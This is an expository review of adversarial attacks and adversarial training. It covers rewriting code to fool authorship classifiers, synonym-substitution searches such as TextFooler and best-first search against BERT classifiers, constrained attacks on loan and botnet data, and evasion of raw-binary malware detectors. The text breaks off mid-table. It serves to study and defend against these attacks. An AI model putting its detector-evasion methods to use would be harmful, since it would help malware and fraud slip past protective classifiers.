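Source code often reveals who wrote it, since programmers differ in how they write loops, name variables and print results. Authorship classifiers turn these habits into a list of numbers. An attacker who found numbers that would fool the classifier could not turn them back into a working program, so the attacker has to edit the code itself.

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, wrote 36 automatic rewrites intended to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as replacing a "for" loop with a "while" loop. They searched over sequences of these rewrites with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. From each selected node, the search tries several random sequences of up to five rewrites and queries the authorship classifier once at the end of each. It alternates between selecting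 the branch with the best average score, the one with the fewest visits and the one with the most varied scores. After a fixed number of rounds, it commits to whichever first rewrite has the best average score and continues from there.

Quiring and colleagues chose tree search because a single rewrite often leaves the classifier's score unchanged, which gives hill climbing no basis for choosing among rewrites. In a linear model nearly every edit changes the score, which may be why hill climbing did so well on the Twitter detector.

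They tested the attack on 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers who had solved the same eight contest problems. Before the attack, a random forest classifier was 90.4% accurate and a neural network was 88.4% accurate. The attack reduced the accuracy of both to about 1%. Most successful attacks added, changed or removed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines.

Imitating a particular programmer was harder. When the attacker had two files by the target, attempts among 20 programmers succeeded 77.3% of the time against the random forest and 81.3% against the neural network. Without those files, the rates were 71.2% and 69.1%, respectively. One attempt needed only four rewrites: defining a new name for a number type, changing a loop, moving a declaration out of the loop, and printing with a different function. Fifteen people tried to tell altered files from originals and were right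 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

All the altered programs still gave the right output on the contest's test data, but this does not prove that their behaviour is unchanged. For instance, one rewrite replaces text of any length with a fixed-size array, which could fail on an input too long for the array.

### Training on edited programs

None of these four groups trained a model on what its search found. For images, the searches take too long. At one minute per image, attacking the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take about 35 days. Much of that time is spent on simulations, because the attacker has to query the model after each random edit to check for an error, and a whole simulation yields only one result. Tree search has been more useful for training in Go, where *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) uses it to train an attacker.

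Creating the candidates is also an obstacle with source code. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* that graphics processors can't rewrite and check programs alongside the weight updates. Their adversarial training of authorship classifiers took more than 20 days.

Their alternative took less than 12 hours. It converts every program to a standard form before both training and use, for example by always writing loops the same way. If two versions of a program have the same standard form, the classifier must give them the same answer. Under the attack of Quiring and colleagues, accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher than with adversarial training. The method protects only against rewrites that the standard form undoes. The conversion also removes clues to authorship, so the classifier can no longer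 distinguish two programmers who differ only in their choice of loop.

In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) made adversarial training practical by moving most of the search out of the training loop. Before training, they applied each of eight rewrites to every program, usually leaving a gap for a name or a piece of text. For example, one rewrite inserts a print statement with its text left blank. During training, they used a gradient step to choose what filled the gap. Training against image patches divides the work in a similar way.

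The models predict a function's name from its code. The table gives their F1 scores on Python functions. F1 combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of right words that the model predicts. The attacker may use one rewrite and fills the gap with a gradient step.

| Training | Model that reads text: unaltered / attacked | Model that reads syntax trees: unaltered / attacked |
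|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.9 / 16.2 | 37.4 / 21.0 |
| One random rewrite added per program | 29.8 / 20.9 | 36.8 / 20.8 |
| Adversarial, gaps filled at random | 36.6 / 29.8 | 37.6 / 22.5 |
| Adversarial, gaps filled by gradient | 36.2 / 32.2 | 37.3 / 23.8 |

Filling the gaps at random produced most of the improvement for the model that reads text, and its scores on unaltered code rose too. The other model, which samples paths through a program's syntax tree, gained little. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because one rewrite can alter several of those paths at once.

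Training on single rewrites also helped against longer sequences. On a set of Java functions, sequences of five rewrites lowered an ordinary text-reading model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but an adversarially trained one's score fell only from 37.8 to 29.7. The attacker tried a random sample of the 32,768 possible sequences, so a tree search might have found more damaging ones. But the result suggests that training may not need to search over long sequences.

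Adding rewritten programs to the training data is still the main defence for code models, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The survey calls for varied, fast and provably correct rewriting tools, and warns that training on unnatural code can harm performance on ordinary code. Some newer methods build in robustness earlier. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) trains a model to represent equivalent programs similarly, using rewrites that occur in ordinary code, such as renamed variables and reversed branches. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model on behaviour-preserving rewrites before it edits code.

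Some evidence suggests that such pretraining helps. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four kinds of rewrite to the functions in its test set. Most models became worse at finding security flaws, but UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average. UniXcoder's pretraining had also taught it to match related representations of code. The test used fixed rewrites and did not search for the most damaging combination. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) searches greedily among eight rewrites to fool models that compare compiled programs, and reports high success rates with very small changes.

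## Word substitutions: search methods and training on their results

Swapping words for synonyms is also a sequence of edits, but the altered texts don't need compiling or testing, so a program can make thousands of them and use them in training immediately. The number of allowed texts grows quickly with the length of the original. For example, if a film review says "Such an amazing movie!" and the permitted swaps are "extraordinary" or "incredible" for "amazing" and "film" for "movie", there are 3 × 2 = 6 allowed texts, including the original. If $n$ words each have $K$ permitted synonyms, there are $(K+1)^n$.

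*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) uses IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews that a model must label as positive or negative. An average review has 242 words, of which about 97 have permitted synonyms, 3.6 each on average. If all 97 words can change at once, this gives roughly $10^{64}$ possible texts. The paper's attacks may change only 10% of the words, or 25 in an average review, which by the same averages leaves about $10^{37}$ texts. SST-2, a set of much shorter film comments, has an average of only 28 possible texts per comment, few enough to try them all.

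### Permitted swaps, validity checks and search order

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, divide an attack on text into three parts, following an earlier framework:

- **Permitted swaps.** The candidates may come from a dictionary such as WordNet, which lists synonyms for each sense of a word. They may also be a word's nearest neighbours among word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A third source is a language model such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words.
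- **Validity checks.** A program rejects swaps that seem to spoil the grammar or change the meaning.
- **Search order.** The attack decides which swaps to try first and which to keep.

The first two parts define the allowed set, and the third is a search method. Ivgi and Berant start from a list of synonyms based on embeddings and apply three checks. The new word must be the same part of speech. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the small language model GPT-2, may rise by at most 25%. Finally, the 15 words around the swap must be similar enough to the original according to a sentence encoder, which turns a passage into numbers that reflect its meaning.

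### Greedy search and TextFooler

Greedy search tries every permitted swap, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct answer, and repeats. For an average IMDB review, one step takes about 350 runs of the model (97.3 × 3.6), so a limit of 1,000 runs allows only two full steps.

Choosing the position before the word takes far fewer model runs. Ivgi and Berant try one random synonym in each of the 97 positions, one at a time, pick the position where this hurts the model most, and then try that word's synonyms, of which there are 3.6 on average. Each step takes about 101 runs, so 1,000 runs allow nearly ten swaps. However, the search can miss a position where the random synonym is harmless but another would have fooled the model.

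Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, had already separated the choice of which words to replace from the choice of replacements. Their greedy attack blanks out each word in turn to find the most influential positions, then tries 500 common words at each of those positions. Changing five words of a 326-word review this way takes about 2,800 runs of the model. The replacements don't have to be synonyms, so the attack can easily change what the review means.

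TextFooler, the attack of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, does use synonyms, and it ranks the positions only once:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct answer falls.
2. Leave out words such as "the" and "when", and start with the word whose deletion had the largest effect.
3. Collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. Keep those that are the same part of speech and that leave the sentence similar in meaning, according to a sentence encoder.
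4. If any of them fools the model, use the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise, keep the one that most lowers the probability of the correct answer, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and running the classifier 1,134 times per review. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 166 runs per review. Most of this drop depended on the word ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random, accuracy on MR was still 68.3%.

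### Genetic search

TextFooler never reverses a swap, so an early mistake stays in the text. Keeping a population of texts offers some protection against this. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) start with 60 copies of a review, each with one word changed. They then run much the same loop as the genetic attacks on images, except that children inherit words instead of pixel changes. To mutate a child, the program picks a random word, finds its eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that a language model scores as most natural in that position, and inserts the one that moves the classifier's output furthest toward the wrong label.

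Within 20 generations, the attack fooled an older type of network on 97% of the reviews that the network had classified correctly. Applying the same mutations greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52%. The genetic search also changed fewer words, an average of 14.7% compared with 19%. If each child takes four runs of the network to choose a word and one more to score the result, 20 generations of 60 texts take 6,000 runs.

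Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler did even better than the genetic search, succeeding on 99.7% of IMDB reviews against a similar network. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gave both searches the same validity checks, and the genetic search then succeeded more often. TextFooler's apparent lead had come from its looser checks, which allowed more substitutions.

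### Best-first search

Ivgi and Berant's own best-first attack, BFF, keeps a list of all the texts it has tried and always extends the one with the lowest probability for the correct answer. They illustrate the benefit with a positive review. After one swap, the two best texts have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65. Greedy search continues from the text at 0.60 and finds no adversarial example. Two texts that fool the model, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, can only be reached from the text at 0.65. BFF still has that text on its list and returns to it once all the texts that follow from the one at 0.60 have probabilities above 0.65.

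Such dead ends occur because the attack may replace each original word only once. If it has changed "amazing" to "incredible", it can't try "extraordinary" without backtracking. Each swap also uses up part of the 10% limit. Unlike A*, best-first search can't guarantee the smallest change to the text, because it ranks candidates only by the model's probabilities.

Ivgi and Berant compared four attacks on an ordinary BERT classifier, giving each attack the same allowed set and 2,000 runs per review. Accuracy on IMDB fell to 73.1% under random sampling, 70.2% under TextFooler, 54.1% under the genetic search and 49.9% under best-first search. TextFooler found many adversarial examples quickly but then stopped improving, however many runs remained. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, it did worse than random sampling, leaving accuracy at 67.7%, while random sampling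 lowered it to 62.1%.

### What gradients can do for text

With access to the weights, an attacker can rank all the swaps without running the model on each. HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, represents the word at position $i$ by a list of zeros with a single 1 for the word that is there. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ moves the 1, so the derivatives of the loss $L$ give an estimate of the effect:

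$$\Delta L\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Suppose the word at one position is "good", and the derivatives there are −0.8 for "good", −0.3 for "decent" and −1.1 for "great". Changing "good" to "decent" should raise the loss by 0.5, and changing it to "great" should lower it by 0.3. One forward and one backward pass give these estimates for every position and every word, while greedy search needs 350 forward passes. The estimates assume that the loss changes linearly between words, so they can be wrong. A beam search over several sequences of swaps corrects some of the errors by recomputing the gradient after each swap.

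Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip mainly to change single letters in news articles. It fooled an ordinary classifier on 98.2% of the articles. Adversarial training with random letter changes reduced this only to 95.6%, while training with changes chosen by gradient reduced it to 69.3% and also lowered the error rate on unaltered articles from 8.3% to 7.7%. To save time, the training attack made all its changes after a single backward pass, so it was weaker than the beam search used in the test.

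Replacing whole words was harder. With strict checks on meaning and at most two swaps, HotFlip produced adversarial examples for only 41 (2%) of the film comments that the model had classified correctly. Ivgi and Berant point out that newer models split many words into pieces, and HotFlip can't replace a word with one that has a different number of pieces.

FreeLB, from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, does without real words. It adds a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings of the whole text and adjusts it with PGD, scaling each gradient to unit length instead of using only its signs:

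$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the total change. As in "free" adversarial training, the backward passes that compute $g_t$ also give the weight gradients, but FreeLB averages these over all the steps before updating the model. The altered embeddings usually don't match those of any real words, so the result can't be written as a sentence.

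Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and it raised BERT's average score on a set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. They also call their attacker "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no word swap can. This holds only if $\varepsilon$ is large enough for their attacker to turn the embeddings of all the words the other attacker may change into those of any permitted synonyms.

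### Training results

Ivgi and Berant trained BERT on IMDB for three epochs with each method. In online training, half of every batch was ordinary reviews and half was altered ones, and finding each altered review took up to 1,000 runs of the current model. In offline training, they added one altered version of each review to the data and trained a new model. They also tried adding random texts from the allowed set, which requires no runs of the model.

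They then attacked 1,000 test reviews with both best-first search and TextFooler, allowing each 2,000 runs, and counted a review as robust only if both failed.

| Training | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, robust | BoolQ, robust | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 |
| FreeLB | 93.9% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8 |
| TextFooler, offline | 93.4% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56 |
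| Best-first search, offline | 93.7% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60 |
| 4 random samples per text | 93.7% | 57.0% | 58.4% | 4.5 |
| 12 random samples per text | 93.7% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 11.5 |
| TextFooler, online | 93.8% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58 |
| Worst of 1,000 random samples, online | 94.1% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249 |
| Best-first search, online | 94.2% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271 |

Training with online best-first search nearly doubled robust accuracy on IMDB and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered reviews, but took about 270 times as long as ordinary training. The same method had much less room to improve robust accuracy on SST-2, where the sets of allowed substitutions are tiny, and raised it from 80.5% to 85.3%.

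Some methods that take less compute also do well. Online TextFooler took about as long as its offline version and was 18 points more robust on IMDB. FreeLB less than doubled the training time and did better on IMDB than any of the offline methods, but on BoolQ it did worse than using four random samples. Ivgi and Berant conclude that attacks on real text do far better than FreeLB, but on IMDB only the online attacks do.

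Because training took so long, the IMDB results for offline and online search each come from a single run. For the methods that the researchers repeated on IMDB, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 2.1 points, so the ten-point lead of online best-first search is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.7-point difference on BoolQ between 12 random samples and offline best-first search could easily be due to chance.

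### Why random samples beat offline search

The number of examples accounts for part of the result. A single random sample per review gave 50.3% robust accuracy on IMDB, compared with 54.3% for a single example found by offline best-first search. Four random samples did better than the one searched example and took far less time to generate. Using more than eight brought no further improvement on IMDB.

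The other reason is that offline examples show where the old model fails, and the new model has different weaknesses. Ivgi and Berant came close to isolating this effect by picking the worst of 1,000 random texts for each review, both offline and online. Under a best-first search attack, the offline version had 52.9% accuracy, barely more than the ordinary model's 49.9%, while the online version had 68.5%. Both versions used the same random search, but the online version ran it against the current weights. It also produced a new example in each of the three epochs, but that can't explain much of the gap, because even 12 random samples don't match online search.

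Earlier attempts at offline training had also been disappointing. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the 25,000 in the training set. The resulting model classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no more robust to a new attack. Jin and colleagues added the TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT on MR, and accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

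### Robustness to other searches

A model might learn to resist one search method without becoming robust, as happened with the fast gradient method on images. Ivgi and Berant therefore ran four attacks separately on each IMDB model, including a genetic search that none of the models had trained on:

| Training | Random sampling | TextFooler | Best-first search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
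| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| TextFooler, offline | 67.7% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Best-first search, offline | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Random sampling, online | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Best-first search, online | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Online best-first training gave the highest accuracy in every column, tying with random sampling in one. Even against TextFooler, it beat online TextFooler training. Offline TextFooler training improved accuracy against TextFooler but lowered it under random sampling by more than five points.

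All four attacks choose words from the same allowed set. The table therefore shows that robustness carries over from one search order to another, but not whether it extends to new synonyms, spelling mistakes or rewritten sentences.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

The main objection to word-substitution attacks is that many swaps change the right answer, as some hue shifts did for the robot with the coloured balls. Ivgi and Berant give an example in which TextFooler allows "compelling" to be replaced with "unconvincing" in "it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study". The swap makes the comment negative, so a model that then classifies it as negative is right.

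Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average score was 3.28 for TextFooler's texts and 2.70 for the genetic attack's, both below 4 ("agree"). The researchers then tightened TextFooler's checks to match people's judgements and added a grammar checker, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Training on the original TextFooler examples had lowered the model's accuracy, but training on examples that passed the stricter checks did not.

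The studies by the attacks' own designers had been more favourable. In Alzantot and colleagues' test, 92.3% of the answers people gave for altered reviews matched the original label. The two findings are compatible because a long review can lose some of its sense and still be clearly negative, and the label is what matters for a film-review classifier. People may still notice that something is wrong. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested nine attacks with 378 participants, who recognised 60.3% of the adversarial texts as altered by a computer.

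Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced much of the problem to the lists of candidates. They examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. The new word matched the sense used in the text in 20.2% of swaps and belonged to another sense in 75.4%. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would fit, but WordNet also offers "urge". Lists based on embeddings or on BERT looked even worse. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in another sense. BERT sometimes suggested antonyms.

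These figures probably understate the quality of the substitutes from embeddings and BERT, because Chiang and Lee count a word as a synonym only if WordNet lists it. Changing "funny" to "hilarious" can preserve the meaning of a film comment even if a dictionary doesn't list the two as synonyms. But the figures do show that the candidate lists need strong checks, and a search for the most damaging swaps will tend to pick the errors those checks miss.

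Ivgi and Berant tested their stricter allowed set on 25 graduate students, who did the same tasks as the models. Each student saw only one version of a text:

| Data | Original | Random swaps | Swaps found by best-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

On IMDB, the word swaps found by search lowered human accuracy by two points, while the attacks lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 52 points. The study was small, with 50 reviews and two answers for each, but ambiguous texts can account for only a small part of the model's much larger drop. The evidence is weaker for BoolQ, where human accuracy fell by 5.5 points and the model's by about 35. The right answer in BoolQ can depend on a single word in the paragraph, so the researchers also barred the attack from changing words that appear in the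 question.

The stricter set also leaves an attacker fewer options. With TextFooler's larger synonym list, looser checks and no limit on swaps or runs, both TextFooler and best-first search fooled the ordinary model almost every time. Some of the resulting texts no longer mean the same thing as the originals, but others presumably do, and Ivgi and Berant's robustness measurements don't cover those.

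### A cheaper training scheme

Yoo and Qi wanted to make online training fast enough to be practical. Their attack, A2T, works like TextFooler but ranks the words by the size of the gradient at each word's embedding. This ranking takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler runs the model once for every word. A2T also uses a smaller sentence encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Changing only the ranking cut TextFooler's time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for most of the reduction.

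The training scheme also saves time by attacking less often. After one ordinary epoch, the program generates new adversarial examples at the start of each of the next three epochs, so the examples are never more than one epoch old. Each new set is equal in number to only 20% of the training data. Attacking more of the data did not make the model more robust.

The table shows how often five attacks succeeded against BERT before and after this training. BAE takes its candidate words from BERT, while PWWS and PSO take theirs from dictionaries.

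| Attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, A2T training | MR, ordinary | MR, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

These attacks differ from A2T in their permitted swaps or their checks, so they are a harder test than attacks that differ only in search order. The training helped against all of them on the long IMDB reviews, but on the one-sentence MR reviews it made little difference except against A2T and PSO. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and from 85.4% to 85.6% on MR.

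Old adversarial examples are a poor test of a new model for the same reason that they are poor training data. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary IMDB model, and their adversarially trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the adversarially trained model directly, it still succeeded on 66% of reviews.

A variant of A2T takes its candidate words from BERT instead of embeddings. Training on it lowered accuracy on unaltered text in every case, by about 1 point on IMDB and 2.4 points on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, making some training labels wrong. This agrees with what Morris and colleagues saw when they trained on TextFooler's looser examples.

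### Work of 2025 and 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses genetic search. With access only to the model's outputs, it evolves texts that the model misclassifies and that stay as close as possible to the original.

A learned attacker can manage with far fewer runs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, train a small part of a BERT model, about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million weights, to propose replacements that lower a particular classifier's confidence. The attack then finds the three most influential positions in a text and tries up to 40 proposals for each. The classifiers judge whether one sentence follows from another:

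| Attack | SNLI: accuracy left | Runs | MNLI: accuracy left | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 13 | 0.9% | 15 |
| The same attack with untrained BERT | 5.7% | 18 | 3.0% | 14 |
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 9.6% | 78 |

The run counts leave out the queries needed to train the attacker, so training saves queries overall only if the attacker is then used on many texts. Training also explains only part of the advantage, since BERT's untrained proposals already cut accuracy on MNLI to 3.0%. Much of the rest may come from a larger set of allowed changes. RL-ATTACK has no grammar check and can insert any piece of a word, and one of its successful attacks changes "people." to "peopleg". A reader would take this for a typing error and the right answer stays the same, but TextFooler is not allowed to make such a change. Morris and colleagues found the same flaw in the early claims for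 TextFooler, which also compared attacks that were allowed different changes.

Other recent work tries to rule out adversarial examples, which a search cannot do when there are $10^{37}$ possible texts. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) aim to certify that a model gives the same answer for every combination of permitted swaps. Both define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, so a model may have to ignore some swaps that change the meaning. Certification has also been hard to extend to models such as BERT because, as Ivgi and Berant explain, the bounds become too loose to be useful after passing through many layers.

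## Malware, network traffic and tabular records

For programs, network traffic and tabular records, the allowed set of altered inputs depends on rules as well as on distance from the original. An altered program must still do what the original did, and one wrong byte may stop it from running at all. In an altered record, counts must be whole numbers, some columns must agree with each other, and others are outside the attacker's control. Ordinary software may reject a loan application whose figures don't add up before it reaches a model. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) sets out such rules for four datasets. Its dataset on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) has 360 rules relating 756 columns.

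Attacks designed for images do not enforce the rules for which values are valid in a tabular record. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports altered records with values as high as 247,739 in a column that should hold a category. Enforcing the rules during the attack prevented this and took little extra time.

### One loan application

Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant won't repay, and rejects anyone above 0.50. An applicant asks for 10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month and has seven open credit accounts. The monthly instalment $I$ follows from the loan $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$:

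$$I=\frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

This gives 332.14. A gradient attack treats the loan, the instalment and the number of accounts as independent and moves each in the direction that lowers the estimated risk.

| Record | Loan | Instalment | Open accounts | Estimated risk | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 332.14 | 7 | 0.58 | Yes |
| After a gradient step | 9,800 | 320.00 | 6.6 | 0.47 | No |
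| The same record, repaired | 9,800 | 325.50 | 7 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Search, first edit | 9,500 | 315.54 | 7 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Search, second edit | 9,500 | 315.54 | 6 | 0.48 | Yes |

The gradient step fools the model, but it produces an impossible record, with 6.6 accounts and an instalment that doesn't match the 325.50 due on a loan of 9,800. Once both errors are corrected, the model rejects the application again. A search can instead change only the loan and the number of accounts, in whole steps, and recalculate the instalment each time, so that every record it tries is possible. In this example, the search fools the model with two edits.

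The change must also leave the correct answer the same, but someone who borrows less may really be more likely to repay. Limiting the distance between the original and altered records reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Searching with three scores

MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack of Simonetto and colleagues, allows candidates to break rules during the search but penalises them. Each candidate gets three scores, and lower is better for each: the probability of the class the attacker wants to avoid, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules. If two values should be equal, the penalty is the difference between them. If $a$ should not exceed $b$, the penalty is $\max(0,\,a-b)$. The record after the gradient step would have a penalty of 5.50 for its instalment and 0.4 for its accounts, before the program puts the columns on a common scale.

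Adding the three scores would mean deciding in advance how much distance a given drop in risk is worth. MoEvA2 avoids this by checking whether one candidate dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The search's first edit would dominate a record with the same loan, eight accounts and a risk of 0.53. It doesn't dominate the repaired record, which has a higher risk but is closer to the original.

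The search starts from copies of the original record, which already satisfies all the rules. Each generation mixes and mutates candidates, as in other genetic attacks. MoEvA2 first keeps the candidates that no other dominates, then those that only this first group dominates, and so on until the population is full. If the last group is too large to fit, MoEvA2 picks a varied selection from it.

On 4,000 loan applications that a neural network had rejected, plain PGD changed the network's answer for 22.2%, but every altered record broke a rule. After a solver repaired the records, none fooled the network. C-PGD, a version of PGD with the penalties built into its loss, succeeded on 9.85% of the applications, and MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48%. On the botnet data, C-PGD failed on all 389 malicious examples and MoEvA2 succeeded on all of them. Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure to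 the 360 penalty terms, whose gradients can point in opposite directions. MoEvA2 needed many generations on the botnet data, succeeding on only 12.92% of the examples after 100 generations and on all of them after 1,000.

Random forests held up better, with MoEvA2 succeeding on between 5.41% (botnets) and 41.51% (loans). An exact attack on the trees might find more.

Retraining on MoEvA2's examples protected some models much more than others. The researchers generated the examples offline, then tested the retrained models with changes up to four times as large. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 100% to 0.8% on the botnet network, but only from 97.48% to 85.20% on the loan network. Retraining the loan network on the same number of C-PGD examples lowered the rate only to 94.90%. For the forests, retraining on MoEvA2's examples lowered the attack's success rate from 41.51% to 3.90% on loans, but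 only from 39.30% to 37.69% on malware.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding rules. They created new yes-or-no columns, each recording whether exactly one of two existing columns was at or above its average, and required these new columns to be correct in altered records. MoEvA2's success fell to 80.43% on the loan network and to zero on the botnet network. These results may overstate the protection, because a lender's software would calculate the new columns from whatever the applicant entered, so a real applicant couldn't get them wrong. A fairer test would recalculate them after every edit, as the search in the loan example does with the instalment.

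### Can impossible examples protect against real attacks?

Realistic examples take a long time to make. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a list of numbers describing a malicious program. AIMED, a genetic search that edits the program file and runs it to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds. If training on PGD's examples also protected against AIMED, developers could skip the slow search.

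The researchers tested this idea on text, botnet traffic and malware. In each case they trained one model on a fast, unrealistic attack and another on the same number of realistic examples, then measured both models' accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Data | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
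| Film comments | Letter changes | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | Letter changes | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | PGD | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | PGD | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on the unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic (the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table), some for text and almost none for malware. Making four times as many of them didn't help with text or malware. MoEvA2's malware examples satisfied every rule the researchers had written down for the features, but that wasn't enough either. A model trained on them scored only 75.8%, and no real file was guaranteed to match those features.

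Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the changes that each pair of attacks made to the same inputs. They compared direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, 0.89 to 0.92 for text and only 0.39 for malware. They measured size relative to the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants. For malware, the average relative size was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE also relied mainly on the same feature. To explain why protection was only partial for text, despite the similar direction and size, the researchers add that TextFooler's examples were spread over a wider area.

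This account is plausible, but it rests on three domains, and the malware experiment can't separate the effect of the changes' direction from the effect of their size. The unrealistic attacks in that experiment had a tight distance limit, so their changes were about 2,000 times smaller than AIMED's. A feature search with a much larger limit might have produced more useful examples.

Only the malware experiment trains on gradient examples and tests with a search over real objects. The letter changes don't use gradients, and FENCE is a gradient attack that keeps the traffic figures consistent. The 100% figure for botnets therefore shows that training against one gradient attack stopped another. Since MoEvA2 broke a botnet network on which C-PGD had found no adversarial examples, the PGD-trained model would need to be tested with a search attack before it could be called robust.

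### Training on working malware

Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained such a detector against three attacks meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones, the second moves code to another place in the file, and the third appends bytes that never run. The first two combine search with gradients by generating random valid edits and keeping those that agree with the direction of the gradient.

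At the speed of earlier work, making enough instruction-replacement examples for one training epoch would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues reduced this to between one and ten days by fixing slow code, running over 140 attacks in parallel and stopping each attack early. The table shows the effect of stopping early for the attack that moves code. The test attack could make up to 200 passes over each program, and the detection rate is measured at a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless files.

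| Passes in the training attack | Time per example | Success of the test attack | Unaltered malware detected |
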